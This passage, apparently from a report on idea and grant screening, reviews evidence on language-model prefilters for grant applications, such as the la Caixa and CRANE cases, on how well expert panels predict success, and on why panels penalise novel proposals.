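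Bell and colleagues also built a more cautious two-step version, which removed 21% of the ideas without losing any first-place winner. If each of the 21 contests had one winner, removing the same share of ideas at random would have lost about four or five of them, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The screen could still lose winners in other contests, because a screen that loses one winner in ten on average would lose none in 21 contests about 11% of the time.

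All these figures measure agreement with experts. Nobody checked which products later sold, so rejecting an idea that the experts wrongly dismissed counts as correct. The same is true of a test on a 22nd contest, in which the model predicted the choices of the company's own experts better than outside experts did. The model can therefore help when the company's experts are short of time, but the results don't show whether those experts chose well.

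In *Smarter Idea Selection* (2026), a guide for managers, the researchers advise lighter cuts in emerging fields, because an idea with unusual vocabulary may be the start of a new product category. They also advise against using the same cut-off everywhere, and suggest recording how many hours each screen saves and how many good ideas it misses.

Large numbers of AI-generated proposals would make filtering by word atypicality even riskier. If a model contributes thousands of variations on a few themes, the words it uses most become the most common words in the whole set. A proposal on any other theme then looks atypical, and the filter is more likely to remove it. This is a good reason to merge duplicates before measuring atypicality.

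### Language models as a first filter for grants

Grant applications are much longer than contest entries and usually come from trained researchers, so they are less likely to be off-topic or incoherent. Two recent studies tested whether language models can still predict which ones reviewers will rank low.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,267 applications made in 2023 to two British funding councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for economic and social research. Because the applications were confidential, the researchers had to work on a secure system without internet access and could use only models that anyone can download. They tested six, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave the models only the sections on the project's vision and approach,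 without the budget or team details.

Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the best results. The researchers ran it ten times on each application, varying the instructions slightly, and averaged the scores. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, but only 0.17 with the funding panel members' preliminary scores.

Human reviewers did not agree much either. Gemma's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.19 on average, fairly close to the 0.24 between two reviewers. Its correlation with individual panel members was only 0.14, much lower than the 0.38 between members. But panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made them agree more. They also scored only applications that had already done well with reviewers, and any ranking is harder to predict once the weakest entries have been removed.

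Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as a choice between two applications, in which Gemma would pick the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They note that its real accuracy could be higher, since the reviewers' averages are themselves unreliable. As a rough estimate, if reviewers agree only because each partly recognises quality, a correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers means that each reviewer's scores have a correlation of √0.24, or 0.49, with quality. Gemma's correlation with quality would then be 0.19 / 0.49, or just under 0.4. However, this counts everything reviewers have in common as quality, including any shared taste for fashionable topics.

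Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had earlier tried a similar test in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, using 142 publicly available applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. Scores from a range of models had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. Gemma 3 27B had the highest correlation, 0.33, which was about 56% of the correlation between the human reviewers. With so few applications, Gemma's true correlation could easily be below 0.2 or above 0.4.

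Gemma's correlation with the experts was 0.33 when it saw only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it saw the full text. The difference may be chance, but it doesn't suggest that Gemma made good use of the detailed methods. Based on similar results with journal articles, Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models may pick up on topics and methods that reviewers in a field tend to like. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.34 between models, so the models on a panel would make many of the same mistakes.

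A model could learn to repeat a past mistake from the Swedish competition. Wennerås and Wold found in 1997 that women needed to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores.

### What a correlation of 0.26 would cost

Thelwall and colleagues conclude that language models are too inaccurate to replace experts on the final panel, but might help identify the weakest applications for quick rejection. They do not report how many highly rated applications such a filter would remove. The table gives an estimate alongside figures from idea contests. The estimate assumes that the models' and reviewers' scores both follow a bell curve, and counts an application as good if reviewers would put it in their top tenth.

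| Share of pile removed | Good ones lost at random | Limit from Hyve's clients | Bell and colleagues' best model | Language model with correlation 0.26 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 15% | – | 12% |
| 44% | 44% | 26% | 14% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | – | 32% |

The language model would meet the clients' standard for a light cut and narrowly miss it for a deep one. Bell and colleagues' model looks far better at 44%, but the comparison is loose. A contest shortlist differs from a reviewer's top tenth, and contest entries probably include more obviously bad ideas. The estimate also depends on the bell-curve assumption. If language models identify hopeless applications more reliably than they rank decent ones, a light cut would be safer than estimated. A funder could check this by drawing an ISE curve from its own past applications.

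Such a filter should cut by rank rather than by a fixed pass mark. In one of the engineering calls, the human scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, a pass mark of 4 would remove about a third of the applications using the human scores, but fewer than one in a hundred using Gemma's.

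Newer and larger models may do better, though nobody has tested them on these applications. Results also depend on the type of proposal. Thelwall and colleagues cite a study of requests to use physics equipment in which correlations with experts' judgments ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool.

### A filter that needs two people to agree

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses AI in this way for its main biomedical programme, which offers grants of up to €1 million over three years. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation trained its system on successful applications from earlier years and says it helps find the most promising proposals more efficiently.

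The system flags the applications with the lowest predicted chance of success, and two human experts quickly read each one. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the foundation rejects an application early only if the system flags it and both readers consider it weak. Every other application gets a full review by three experts.

In the 2025 round, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications. The readers rescued 46 of them, and the foundation rejected the other 76. If every application would otherwise have received three full reviews, the rejections saved 228 of 2,142 reviews, or about 11%, but the foundation had to arrange 244 quick readings. The saving is modest, and it depends on a quick reading taking much less time than a full review.

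That effort protects the foundation against the system's mistakes. Readers disagreed with more than a third of its flags, and without a human check those 46 applications would have been lost. The readers' decision to keep them does not prove that they were good. Knowing how many later won a grant would be more informative.

The readers may not be a fully independent check either. If they know the system has flagged an application, they may look for reasons to agree. Mixing in some unflagged applications, without telling the readers which were which, would reduce this problem. A subtler problem is that the system learned from awards made by similar experts. *AI-assisted Pre-screening of Biomedical Research Proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), which describes the foundation's pilot, acknowledges the criticism that close agreement with past reviews may show only that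 an algorithm has copied their biases. For instance, if reviewers used to mark down clumsy English, a system could learn to penalise applicants who are not native speakers, and two readers with the same prejudice would then confirm the rejection.

### A filter that rejected half by itself

CRANE, a British network of cybersecurity researchers, gave AI much more power. Its call page, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, offered about £580,000 for pilot projects, up to £50,000 each. The money came through UKRI. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person assessed them.

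There is a case for using AI alone on a call like this. Thelwall and colleagues suggest it might be acceptable for small grants, where a thorough expert review could take time worth a large part of the award. CRANE also had a tight schedule, since applications closed on 31 July and a panel was due to meet in the first half of September. Human reviewers also agree so little with one another that a rejected applicant might have fared no better with a single hurried expert.

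But cutting so deeply made mistakes much more likely. Suppose that both CRANE and "la Caixa" had used a model with a correlation of 0.26. By the same estimate as in the table, removing half of the applications would lose 32% of those that reviewers would put in their top tenth. Flagging 17%, as "la Caixa" did, would flag about 7% of these top applications, and the two readers would bring the loss below 5% even if they rescued good applications no more often than others. In this example, the smaller cut accounts for most of the reduction in losses, and the human readers account for the rest.

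CRANE had also told applicants that it welcomed speculative and adventurous proposals. Such proposals have few successful precedents, so a filter's record on ordinary applications would be a poor guide to how it treated speculative ones.

Academics reacted with dismay. The same month, UKRI had promised to keep human judgement at the centre of funding decisions, yet no human had judged the proposals of half the applicants to this UKRI-funded call. On 5 October, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE would reassess every application. By then, the planned start period for the winning projects had already begun, so any time the filter had saved was probably lost.

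Some objections would remain even if the filter were accurate. Under the usual British system, academics make most of the judgements that decide who gets a grant. Thelwall and colleagues point out that when a language model replaces them, responsibility for those judgements moves to the funder, which then has to watch for bias and answer for the results. They also expect applicants to start writing for the model instead of for experts. A filter that worked well on old applications could then become less accurate.

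The European Research Council takes a stricter view of its reviewers' responsibilities. Its guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), bar reviewers from using AI to summarize or assess proposals, even if the AI runs on their own computer and nothing can leak. The council regards understanding and judging a proposal as the reviewer's own job, so better security or accuracy would not resolve its objection. Reviewers may still use AI to look up background on the topic.

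CRANE's second review could at least produce evidence that funders rarely have. If its experts score the applications without knowing which ones the AI rejected, CRANE can count how many of the rejected applications the experts would have funded. That would still measure the AI against human opinion, but on a real funding call, with the AI rejecting a share of applications that other funders may be tempted to match.

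## How well experts predict which ideas will succeed

The filters described so far were mostly tested against expert opinion, which is a useful standard only if experts can tell which ideas will work. Checking this requires recording experts' opinions early and comparing them with the outcomes years later. Few organisations do this, and most of those that do have results only for the ideas they accepted.

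### How missing rejects distort the record

Suppose a panel scores ten proposals, each of which would turn out to have a value between 1 and 10 if carried out.

| Panel's score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 7 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Across all ten proposals, score and value correlate at 0.60, and the four that the panel chose are worth 7.5 on average, compared with 4.2 for the other six. But the funder funds only those top four, and among them the correlation is 0.12, so someone who studied only the funded projects would conclude that the panel was nearly guessing. The funder also never learns that the proposal with a score of 5 was worth more than three of the four it funded.

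Statisticians call this restriction of range. The accepted proposals all have high scores, so their scores differ little, and luck explains most of the remaining differences in value. If scores and values follow bell curves, the correlation among accepted proposals is:

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Here r is the accuracy across the whole pile, and u is the standard deviation of the accepted proposals' scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. For a funder that accepts the top fifth, u is about 0.47. A panel with a true accuracy of 0.5 will appear to have an accuracy of 0.26, and one with a true accuracy of 0.3 will appear to have 0.15.

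A researcher can invert the formula to estimate r, but must assume that the rejected proposals would have followed the same pattern. Acceptance can also change how an idea turns out, because money and encouragement help even a mediocre one. Researchers can test predictions better by following every idea, whatever its rating, and keeping the rating from affecting what happens to the idea next.

### Inventions followed up whatever their rating

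The Inventor's Assistance Program at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, came close to the first half of that test. For about US$185, an analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours evaluating an invention. The analyst rated it on 37 criteria, such as profitability and technical risk, and proposed an overall grade from A to E. Colleagues then met to decide the final grade. Inventors could ignore the advice.

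Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, used telephone surveys to find out which inventions had ever gone on sale. They had results for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 and a second sample of 465 from 1994 to 2001.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–1993 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
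| B: promising, collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts in the first period predicted success for 148 inventions, 26% of the total. These included 45 of the 60 inventions that reached the market, a recall of 75%. The other 103 never went on sale. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.38.

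In the second period, judging from their grades, the analysts caught only about 14 of the 40 successes, a recall of 35%, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. Overall accuracy did not reflect this decline, rising from 79% to 81%, because nine ideas in ten fail and a judge who gives nearly everything a D will usually be right. The analysts had become stricter, but they would still have caught about 60% of the successes if they had told successes from failures as well as before. With only 40 successes in the sample, chance may account for some of the drop.

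The same problem affects claims about simple formulas. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli modelled the analysts' method with a rule that counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately. The rule correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in later tests. If about nine in ten of those ideas also failed, predicting failure every time would have been at least as accurate, without identifying a single success.

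These correlations are between yes-or-no variables, which makes them lower than the r in the survival formula used earlier. Converted to that formula's scale, they are about 0.7 for the first period and just over 0.3 for the second.

The inventors saw their grades, so a poor grade could have discouraged some of them and caused their inventions to fail. Åstebro and Koehler cite an analysis by Åstebro and Chen that found this effect was small. Åstebro and Koehler also found that the analysts' judgements implied chances of success that were too high and too extreme. Each analyst compared an invention with a few similar cases from the files and had no figures on how often inventions in general succeeded. An expert who ranks ideas well can therefore still be badly wrong about whether the top one is worth an expensive test.

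### Start-ups whose founders never saw the ratings

The Venture Mentoring Service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives free advice to people with business ideas and turns away very few. Its staff write a short, standard summary of each venture and send it to a pool of more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Without having met the founders, the mentors say whether they want to work with the venture.

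*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) counted how many mentors were interested in each of 652 ventures that joined a mentoring program between 2005 and 2012, and checked which ventures later earned regular revenue. Each venture started with two to four mentors regardless of how many were interested, and founders were not told that number. The study therefore includes results for unpopular ventures as well as popular ones, and the mentors' ratings probably had little effect on those results.

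Of the ventures, 22.4% reached the market. Those that attracted one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so, after adjusting for other features of the venture. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09, which is weak even though the measure pools the opinions of a large and varied group. Wanting to mentor a venture isn't quite the same as expecting it to succeed, so direct forecasts might have been more accurate.

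The average combines fields with very different results. Mentors' interest predicted success in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially when a venture already had a patent application or grew out of academic research. It was not a reliable predictor for consumer websites, business software or consumer products. The published version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and 251 experts and reports the same split. One plausible reason is that a summary of a medical device can describe the technical advance its success depends on, whereas a consumer website's success depends more on public taste and its founders' later changes.

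Much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry, so specialist knowledge did not explain the result. Scott and colleagues caution that this does not show expertise is a handicap, since few mentors were specialists in any one field and the larger group of non-specialists had the advantage of averaging more judgments.

### Products that had already passed a screen

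The website Quirky developed household products from ideas its members sent in, selecting the best of more than 100 ideas a week. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich asked new judges to rate the original descriptions of 160 products that Quirky had sold. Products based on ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher sold about 50% faster.

Consumers predicted sales better than marketing and product-development experts did, but accounts differ on how badly the experts did. *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017), a digest of the study, reports that the experts' ratings predicted sales fairly well but did poorly on other measures, such as the number of units sold. Earlier in the research, Kornish had told Morwood, an innovation consultant, that the experts didn't agree with one another or predict the results.

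About 100 consumers rated each idea, compared with seven experts. That difference probably does not fully explain why the consumers predicted better, since Kornish and Ulrich found that as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions. The consumers were also reporting whether they themselves would buy the product, while the experts had to guess what other people would do. Research proposals seldom have a comparable group of raters whose own preferences help determine which ideas succeed.

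Quirky had already removed most of the weak ideas, which restricted the range of quality throughout the study. Both groups might have looked more accurate on the unscreened ideas. The study also cannot show how many good products Quirky rejected.

### Grant scores and later citations

Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score applications, and the agency converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. Two teams used the same records to study whether these percentiles predict results, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

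Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008, and concluded in 2015 that better scores were consistently associated with more publications and citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, and found that the score explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant with above-median citations would have a better score than one with below-median citations only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

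The underlying numbers hardly conflict. In the larger set, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations before any adjustment. Grants averaged 291 citations with a standard deviation of 574, so the difference is about 54 citations and the correlation is roughly 0.09, which matches the figure from Fang and colleagues. An agency that distributes billions of dollars could gain a lot from a correlation of this size over thousands of grants, but a panel choosing between two good applications would gain almost nothing.

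In the larger analysis, among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19.6% fewer citations. After adjustment for the applicants' previous publications, experience and institutions, the difference was still about 15%, so reviewers had evidently learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. The adjustment removed about a quarter of the association, and that part would be missing if an AI system with no track record had written the proposal.

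Both analyses are subject to restriction of range, because they cover only funded grants. Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth corresponds to about 0.2 across all applications. This correction is only rough, because citations are far from a bell curve and a few famous papers can dominate an average.

### What happened to rejected papers

Rejected papers are easier to follow than rejected grant applications, because the work already exists and the authors can publish it elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up submissions to the 2014 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers and counted citations seven years later, using a logarithmic scale so that a few highly cited papers did not dominate the results.

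Reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.22 with citations among the rejected papers, but only 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Restriction of range explains some of this difference. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers suggests a correlation of about 0.3 across all submissions, which would imply about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower than that, but its standard error is about 0.05, so the gap is not decisive. The result is consistent with a screen that predicts better among low-rated papers than among high-rated ones. However, nearly half of the rejected papers are missing from the comparison, and they were probably cited less than the rejected papers that remain.

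One of the mistakenly rejected papers was cited more often than all but two of the accepted ones. Siler, Lee and Bero reported in 2015 that leading medical journals had also rejected papers that later became highly cited.

On average, though, rejection does predict fewer citations. According to *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, manuscripts that one journal had rejected later received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

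### Agreement is not accuracy

As an experiment, the chairs of the 2014 conference also sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, and 166 papers completed both reviews. The committees made opposite decisions on 43 of them. Both accepted 22 papers, about half of what each committee accepted. Their average scores correlated at 0.55.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Again, the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. The two committees' scores correlated at 0.59.

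The committees agreed least about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentation and had only three in common, so about 89% of these choices would have changed with a different committee. That is only 8% better than chance. Highlights are chosen for qualities such as breadth of appeal as well as for merit, but a laboratory that keeps only its top 3% of proposals should expect similar disagreement.

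More recent reviewing seems no more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee's decisions. It estimated disagreement of 20% to 25% from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend as submissions grew about 24-fold. When checked against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the method somewhat overstated consistency, so the true disagreement may be higher.

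None of these experiments measured whether the committees were right. Two committees that accepted papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly, as Cortes and Lawrence point out, but their decisions would be worthless. Low agreement, however, limits accuracy, because two judges who often contradict each other can't both be reliable. A correlation of 0.55 limits each committee's accuracy to about 0.74, by the same square-root estimate as for the British grant reviewers.

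The 2014 reviewers answered three separate questions about each paper, which makes it possible to compare agreement with accuracy directly.

| What reviewers scored | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with later citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the paper | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Potential for major impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 0.39 | 0.25 |

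The committees agreed more about quality than about any other score, but it was the worst predictor of citations. This comparison somewhat understates how well the quality score predicts citations, because the conference selected papers mainly on that score, which narrowed its range more than the ranges of the other scores. The confidence score was the best predictor, even though it was meant to describe the reviewer and not the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers find easier to use and cite.

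More agreement among reviewers can do harm. When reviewers make different mistakes, a good paper that one committee rejects may succeed with the next, but if they all dislike an unfamiliar method, a good paper that uses it will fail everywhere. A funder that trains its reviewers to agree should therefore check that the training also makes their scores better at predicting results.

### The accuracy to plan for

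The table expresses the studies' results on the scale used in the survival formula, as far as the data allow. The last column depends on bell-curve assumptions, so differences of 0.1 between rows mean little.

| Study | Judgement and outcome | Observed correlation | Approximate r for the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Åstebro and Koehler | Hours of structured assessment; invention reached the market | 0.38, later 0.15 | 0.7, later 0.3 |
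| Scott and colleagues | Mentors' interest after reading a summary; venture reached the market | 0.09 | 0.1, higher in technical fields |
| Fang and colleagues | Grant panel's score; productivity of funded research | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Cortes and Lawrence | Conference reviewers' scores; citations | 0.05 accepted, 0.22 rejected | 0.3 |

The Quirky results are consistent with product experts' predictions having anywhere from no accuracy to modest accuracy. The limited range of products may have hidden some of the experts' skill.

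An expert panel's ratings of research correlate with the citations that research receives at about 0.2 to 0.3, which is the best-supported range. Citations are a poor measure of value. If they correlate with true value at 0.6, a figure chosen for illustration, then ratings that correlate with citations at 0.3 could correlate with value at 0.5. The real figure is lower if reviewers and citing authors share the same fashions.

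A single reader will usually predict success less well than a panel. About half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores was personal opinion that other reviewers did not share. If the average score of three such reviewers correlates with success at r = 0.3, then by Hogarth's formula for averaging judges, each reviewer's score alone would correlate at about 0.25. A screener who has only one expert per proposal, and no record of that expert's past predictions, can expect about that correlation.

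## Why novel proposals are marked down

A single reader's accuracy of about 0.25 is an average over all proposals, and readers may do worse on proposals unlike any they have seen before. In several studies, evaluators marked down or passed over the most novel ideas. It is hard to tell whether those ideas deserved it, because hardly anyone has carried out the rejected ones.

### What counts as novel

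One way to measure a proposal's novelty is to count its unusual combinations of topics. Librarians label medical papers with standard topic terms, and for *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues hired a librarian to label 150 research proposals in the same way. They measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its pairs of terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical and biological papers. A proposal with 12 terms, about the average, has 66 pairs.

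*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea inside an engineering firm, using 574 keywords from the skills employees listed in a staff directory. A pair of keywords counted as new if it had never appeared in the directory, so a project could be new to the firm but routine elsewhere.

Other researchers look at an article's references. A chapter in *Knowledge and Networks* measures how unusual it is for two journals to appear together in one reference list. *The field factor*, a study of industry's influence on science, distinguishes the breadth of new combinations from the intellectual distance between the things combined. It proposes that more industry research in a field could increase breadth and reduce distance.

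The last method is to ask people how original an idea seems, usually on a five-point scale.

A proposal's novelty score, based on new pairs of topic terms, can differ from a reader's judgment of its novelty. A proposal to test a common stomach drug on a rare eye disease would score high if nobody had studied the two together, though a reader might see it as a routine trial. Another proposal might argue that a well-known hormone does the opposite of what textbooks say. This would startle specialists, but the proposal would score zero if all its topic terms had already appeared together hundreds of times.

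Researchers have no agreed definition of novelty, according to *Recognizing, evaluating, and selecting new ideas* (Deichmann, Cattani and Ferriani, 2024). A finding about ideas that combine rarely paired topics may therefore not apply to ideas that challenge an accepted belief.

### A grant competition with randomly assigned readers

Boudreau and colleagues ran their experiment inside a real competition at an American medical school for short proposals on hormone-related disease. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school, only some of whom worked on the disease. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. They did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

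Readers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. Those whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was most distant. Because proposals were assigned to readers at random, closeness must have caused the difference.

Novel proposals also scored lower, by about the same amount with close and distant readers. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, so they adjusted for each proposal's topics and length and for its author's publication record. By their straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points below the least novel. But scores actually rose with novelty at first, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth. This part of the analysis used only 689 scores from roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have contained only about ten.

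### A company that preferred middling novelty

Criscuolo and colleagues studied an engineering firm where eight panels funded small research projects, most costing less than a junior engineer's salary. Of 556 applications between 2006 and 2008, the panels funded 43% in full, rejected about a fifth, and partly funded the rest.

Panels granted a larger share of the amount requested as novelty rose, up to a point, and then a smaller share. The share peaked when about 26% of an application's keyword pairs were new to the firm, and 39% of applications were more novel than that. The penalty was small for most of these. By the researchers' equation, an application more novel than 90% of the others would receive at most about seven percentage points less of its request than a similar one at the peak.

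Panels had a practical reason to be wary of novel projects. One member asked, "Why research something that we'll never actually be able to implement?" Criscuolo and colleagues measured novelty to the firm, so the most novel projects were often furthest from anything it sold. Without data on how the projects turned out, they could not say whether the panels were too cautious.

### Failing to see originality, or not wanting it

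Readers might reject an original idea because they do not notice its originality. *Idea evaluation* (Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford, 2007) tested this with 181 students, who read emails in which six teams planned advertising campaigns. The researchers had written the campaigns to be low, average or high in originality, and the students rated each one's originality from 1 to 5. The students tended to underrate the highly original campaigns. Their ratings were off by 1.23 points for those campaigns, compared with 0.83 for the average ones and 0.91 for the low ones.

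Students who cautiously avoided both ends of the scale would underrate the best campaigns and overrate the worst by the same amount. Only the gap between 1.23 and 0.91, which is fairly small, is therefore evidence that students have particular trouble recognizing originality. The answers treated as correct are also open to question. In one campaign classed as highly original, the team discusses discounts for health club members who bring a friend, and points towards gift certificates. The students may have judged originality better than the researchers did.

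Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, found that people can recognise original ideas and still not choose them. In one experiment, 55 psychology students spent 15 minutes thinking of ways to improve their own course, and then each picked the idea they thought was best. The chosen ideas were no more original or feasible than the average idea. Telling students that a good idea is both original and feasible did not improve their choices.

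In the next experiment, 85 students chose from a ready-made set of 50 ideas. Their ratings of originality and feasibility agreed well with those of trained raters, so they could tell which ideas were original. But students asked for the best ideas picked ones that were less original than the set as a whole, while those asked for creative ideas picked more original ones. Rietzschel and two colleagues, who published these experiments, also reported that people asked for originality were less satisfied with their choices, and that the ideas they chose were rated less effective.

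The students may have wanted changes that their department could make. Preferring feasible ideas is a mistake only if it leads to worse results, and judging that requires some measure of success.

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to each watch ten videos of acts and predict how audiences would respond. He compared their predictions with ratings from more than 13,000 members of the public who later watched the acts. Performers who created acts predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, though they overrated their own. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, managers did no better than members of the public.

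Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that managers tended to undervalue novel acts. Some of those acts did poorly with audiences, but others were among the biggest hits. Most of the managers had once been creators, so a lack of creative experience alone does not explain their judgments.

In a follow-up experiment, Berg randomly assigned some people to invent products and others to list criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four new products, and the inventors more often put the best one first. However, the best product was also highly novel, so inventing may have made people fonder of novelty without making them better judges.

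### Why readers might mark novelty down

The most obvious explanation is uncertainty, since a reader who isn't sure a method will work may take off a point for the risk. But in the medical school's competition, distant readers gave higher scores than close ones, even though they should have been less sure of their judgement. If uncertainty is the reason, readers must specifically dislike ideas for which nobody knows the odds, rather than mark down whatever they don't know well. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this is possible.

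Specialists in the topic marked novel proposals down about as much as outsiders did, so missing expertise does not explain the penalty in any simple way either. But even the specialists may have lacked the relevant expertise, because when a proposal combines two things that nobody has combined before, the closest specialist still has to judge it by experience with something else. Boudreau and colleagues favour this explanation, and suggest that readers misunderstand very novel work because they fit it into what they already know.

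Specialists probably scored proposals in their own area lower because they saw more faults. Anyone can see the benefit of curing a disease, but it takes experience with a method to know how it can fail. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that readers were protecting their own interests. For example, readers were not especially harsh to novel proposals close to their own work, which might have threatened them most. Weighing faults heavily would hurt novel proposals if they have more unresolved details than conventional ones, but the experiment did not measure whether they do.

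A demand for readiness can put novel topics at a disadvantage even when readers make no mistake. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine a researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve speakers of a small language. No dataset exists, and making one might take the first year. A rival proposes to study a popular English-language system and already has data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the rival project more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the lack of earlier work on the small language will keep anyone from studying it.

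Trattner and LaRosa expect AI to make this worse, because panels that no longer trust polished prose may rely more on preliminary data and past achievements, which depend partly on earlier funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores. Those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much later funding over eight years as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers applied less often.

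### The case for marking novelty down

Most novel ideas fail, so a lower average score for novel proposals may be correct. Deichmann and colleagues want organisations to be more open to novelty, but they accept that unusual combinations have negligible or bad results more often than transformative ones.

Famous rejections are weak evidence that evaluators undervalue novel ideas. Film studios turned down *Star Wars*, and Hewlett-Packard turned down Steve Wozniak's personal computer five times, but people remember these cases because the ideas succeeded elsewhere. The odd films and computers that companies were right to reject are mostly forgotten. Deichmann and colleagues warn that this survivor bias also distorts research on novelty.

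Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that the novel proposals were worse on average, but they raise one objection to that view. If novel research sometimes fails badly and sometimes succeeds brilliantly, its scores should vary more than those of conventional research, and they did not. But scores would vary more only if readers could tell which projects would succeed. Readers who cannot do this, and who know that most novel projects fail, would reasonably give them all a similar, slightly low score.

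### A lower average with more of the best ideas

Even if the low scores are correct, a funder who ranks proposals by them can lose most of the best ideas. Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive, 800 conventional and 200 novel. The conventional ones have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The novel ones are worse on average, at −0.5, but more varied, with a standard deviation of 2. Call a proposal exceptional if its quality is above 3. If quality in each group follows a bell curve, about one conventional proposal is exceptional, compared with about eight novel ones.

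Suppose also that readers have no prejudice, and that their accuracy is r = 0.5 for conventional proposals and r = 0.2 for novel ones. They score each proposal with the best estimate of its quality that their information allows. The funder keeps 100 proposals.

| How the funder chooses 100 | Novel proposals kept | Average quality | Exceptional proposals kept, out of about 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected quality | 1 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
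| Random draw | 20 | −0.10 | 0.9 |
| Best 50 of each group | 50 | 0.50 | 3.8 |

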